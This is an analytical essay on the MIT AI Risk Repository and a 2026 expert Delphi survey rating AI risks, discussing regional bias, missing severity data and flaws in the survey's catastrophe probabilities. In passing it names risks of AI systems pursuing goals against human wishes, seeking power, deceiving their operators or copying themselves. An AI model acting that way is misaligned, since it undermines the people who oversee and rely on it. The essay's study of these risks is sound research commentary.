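In 2025, when the repository had 65 source documents, Slattery and colleagues recorded the countries of the corresponding authors. The United States had 18, the United Kingdom 11, China nine and Germany eight. The rest came from 13 other places, including Singapore, India, Iran and Brazil, but none in Africa. At least 45 of the documents (69%) came from Europe, North America or Australia.

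A charge of Western bias is fair with respect to authorship, although China ranks third among countries. Five of the 20 most cited source documents had first authors in mainland China or Hong Kong. Africa and Latin America are much less represented, and Brazil is the only Latin American country included.

It is harder to say whether the catalogue is missing any risks because it leaves out non-English sources. The team needed only one new subdomain as the collection grew from 43 documents to 74, so the subdomains seem broad enough for most new documents. But all of those documents were in English. A better test would be to code a few dozen documents in Arabic, Spanish or Swahili and count the risks that fit no subdomain.

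### Concerns in the news of six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) provides some evidence on whether concerns about AI vary by country. It uses the repository's seven domains to compare news coverage in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. The researchers found 178,172 links to English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, but could download only 31,252 because many of the others were behind paywalls or had disappeared. GPT-4o picked out 20,935 that described an effect of AI on people or society. The researchers then used a language model to summarize the harmful effects and sort them into domains.

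Socioeconomic and environmental harms got the most coverage overall, though outlets in India and Israel gave them a substantially smaller share of their coverage than outlets in the other four countries did. Human-computer interaction got little coverage. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious use, and left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms.

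This is good evidence that priorities differ, but it doesn't show a simple divide between the West and everyone else, since South Africa was on the same side as the United States and Britain. The study also can't show what the repository has missed, because Allaham and colleagues sorted every harm into the repository's own categories and read nothing from the Hindi, Hebrew or Zulu press.

### Why there is no likelihood or severity

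Even a fully global collection would not show a government which risk to deal with first. In the 2026 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues concede that they "could not capture risk likelihood, severity, or interactions between risks".

This follows partly from the team's definition of an AI risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" connected with developing or deploying AI. The definition covers anything that might go wrong, however small or improbable. The source documents were little help, since only eight of the 65 in the 2025 version defined risk. Six of those defined it by both probability and severity, which the database lacks. The team could have rated the entries itself, but that would have meant going beyond its sources' wording.

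The number of entries can't substitute for a ranking, because it measures how many headings authors have given to a subject. In the 2025 version, exposure to toxic content had 8% of the entries, while cyberattacks and weapons had 5%, but this doesn't mean that offensive chatbot replies are a greater danger than biological weapons. Toxic text is common and easy to study, which probably explains why researchers have divided it into so many types.

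### Catastrophic risk

The repository does include catastrophic risks, mainly in subdomains 4.2 (cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm), 7.1 (AI systems that pursue their own goals against human wishes) and 7.2 (dangerous capabilities). Together, these subdomains had about 16% of the entries in 2025. The source documents include well-known papers devoted to the subject, such as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

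The repository does not mark the scale of the risks it lists. Subdomain 4.2 contains both cheaper malware and weapons that could kill millions of people. Subdomain 7.1 ranges from a system that breaches an ethical standard to one that seeks power. A user who wants only the risks that could kill a million people cannot filter for them and has to read the descriptions.

The project's own researchers come closest to making this criticism. In the 2026 survey of experts, Noetel's team warns that the repository's groupings "may have masked important distinctions within each category". They give the example of 4.2, which covers both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone person misusing an ordinary AI tool. Such distinctions matter a great deal to a government deciding how to divide a budget, though hardly at all to an employer checking a hiring tool.

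### How the experts rated the risks

That survey is the team's main response to the lack of a ranking. It was a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. In September 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated the 24 subdomains and could explain their ratings. In October and again in November, they saw the group's answers and anonymous comments. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds.

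For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The scale described each level for ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
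| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to a million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over a million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

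Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and centralization of power. The other 19 were still at 5% or more.

The five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual are a slightly different group. The table compares them with their share of the repository's entries in 2025.

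| Risk | Share of entries | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 5% | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 4% | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3% | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

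Competitive dynamics means a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. It appeared in 21% of the source documents but had only 1% of the entries, probably because most authors who discuss the race need just one heading for it. Ranked by number of entries, it would be near the bottom, yet the experts put it level with weapons. All five risks together had about 17% of the entries, roughly the same as toxic content and lack of robustness, neither of which is in the top five.

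The order within the top five means little, since only 0.05 points separate first from fifth. The count of 18 is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, so a slightly different panel might have put it below the 10% threshold.

The experts also rated who is exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable industries. They gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI. Some panellists disagreed. One compared AI to a knife and argued that if the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would make only blunt knives.

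### Who the experts were

The team invited 826 people from its contact list and colleagues' recommendations, and 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 or so participants came through professional networks and a public self-nomination form. To qualify, they needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance.

People who choose to work on AI risk, and then volunteer for a survey about it, are likely to be more worried than other AI experts. Noetel's team acknowledges this and notes that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But it argues that the results agree with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That margin is too wide to be very reassuring, because a true figure of 2% would be within an order of magnitude of 12%.

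The survey doesn't correct the repository's regional bias either. Of the 211 panellists whose region the team reported, 167 were from North America or Europe, 17 from Asia, three from Latin America and two from Africa.

Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, with 34 rating environmental harm and 120 rating dangerous capabilities. The ranking therefore compares the opinions of different groups, and each group may think its own subject especially serious. This could explain why experts gave environmental harm the same 12% chance of catastrophe, with mitigations, as weapons and cyberattacks.

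One question avoided this problem because it was put to all the experts, who could pick up to three main concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralization with 24%. Dangerous capabilities was also in the top five, but competitive dynamics and false information were not. The case for prioritizing weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and dangerous capabilities is therefore stronger, because all three ranked high on both measures.

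### What counts as a catastrophe

A loss of $100 billion, roughly 0.1% of the world's annual economic output, is enough to count as catastrophic even if nobody dies. It gets the same rating as a million deaths or the global collapse of democracy. The team first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion is rated neither severe nor catastrophic.

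A risk can easily reach the limit. One panellist, for example, wrote that scams cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year, and that the worldwide figure is far above "the catastrophic $20B level". The panellist apparently got $20 billion by dividing $100 billion by the five years of the forecast. On that reading, millions of small frauds together count as a catastrophe. Someone else might have counted only a single disaster, and the published scale doesn't make clear which is right.

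The comment was also misplaced, because the panellist was rating false information and scams have their own subdomain. If other panellists did the same, fraud may account for part of the high rating given to false information.

It is also unclear how much of the harm AI would have to cause. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in how to do the most good. A commenter, Vasco Grilo, wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. If not, Grilo suggested, AI may have "simply become associated" with the risks rather than increased them, because people are building it into practically everything.

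A panellist raised a similar problem, using a formula for estimating kidney function as an example. The formula overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant. Counting the resulting deaths requires deciding what would have happened without the formula, and the panellist pointed out that these patients might not have had insurance for a better test.

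Grilo's objection is strong for fraud and inequality, which were enormous problems before AI. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, such as an AI system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself, because those risks don't exist without AI.

### Why the probabilities can't be added

The eighteen risks with at least a 10% chance each can overlap, so adding their probabilities, which gives at least 180%, doesn't give the chance of at least one catastrophe. That chance would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, if each risk had exactly a 10% chance and all were independent, but they aren't. If an AI system helped terrorists make a biological weapon, the same attack could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and a race between developers might have contributed to it.

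If the catastrophes always happened together, the chance of at least one could be as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, but the ratings are compatible with anything from that to 100%. Noetel's team didn't ask the experts about this overall chance, and warns readers not to infer that at least one catastrophe is likely. The team describes the 24 subdomains in an appendix as designed to be mutually exclusive, but acknowledges in the main text that they overlap.

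The averages also hide disagreement. If four-fifths of a panel put the chance of catastrophe at 2.5% and the rest put it at 50%, the average would be 12%, a figure nobody on the panel believes. According to Noetel's team, the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

### From ratings to policy

The study ranks the repository's 24 subdomains but not its 1,725 entries, so it doesn't distinguish malware from biological weapons, which both fall under subdomain 4.2. It also provides little information about AI welfare, because its scale had no category for harm to AI systems. The team asked experts to adapt the human rights category, but many found this difficult, and the team left the AI welfare results out of its main charts.

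MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary of the study, goes beyond the experts' ratings. It says the experts concluded that AI needs stronger controls, enforceable rules and, for some risks, international coordination. Many of them may well agree, and some of their comments support regulation. But the survey didn't ask which measures would work or what they would cost, so these are mainly the research team's conclusions.

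Noetel's team also argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be "intolerable" under many established frameworks for managing risk, and MIT Sloan made this comparison a heading in its article on the study. The two frameworks it cites come from American agencies that manage dams. Engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failure from its structure and flood records, and they count deaths separately from financial losses. The AI figures are averages of personal judgements, and the survey puts deaths and financial losses in one category. It therefore doesn't show that the experts expect a 10% chance of a million deaths, which would be intolerable by any standard.
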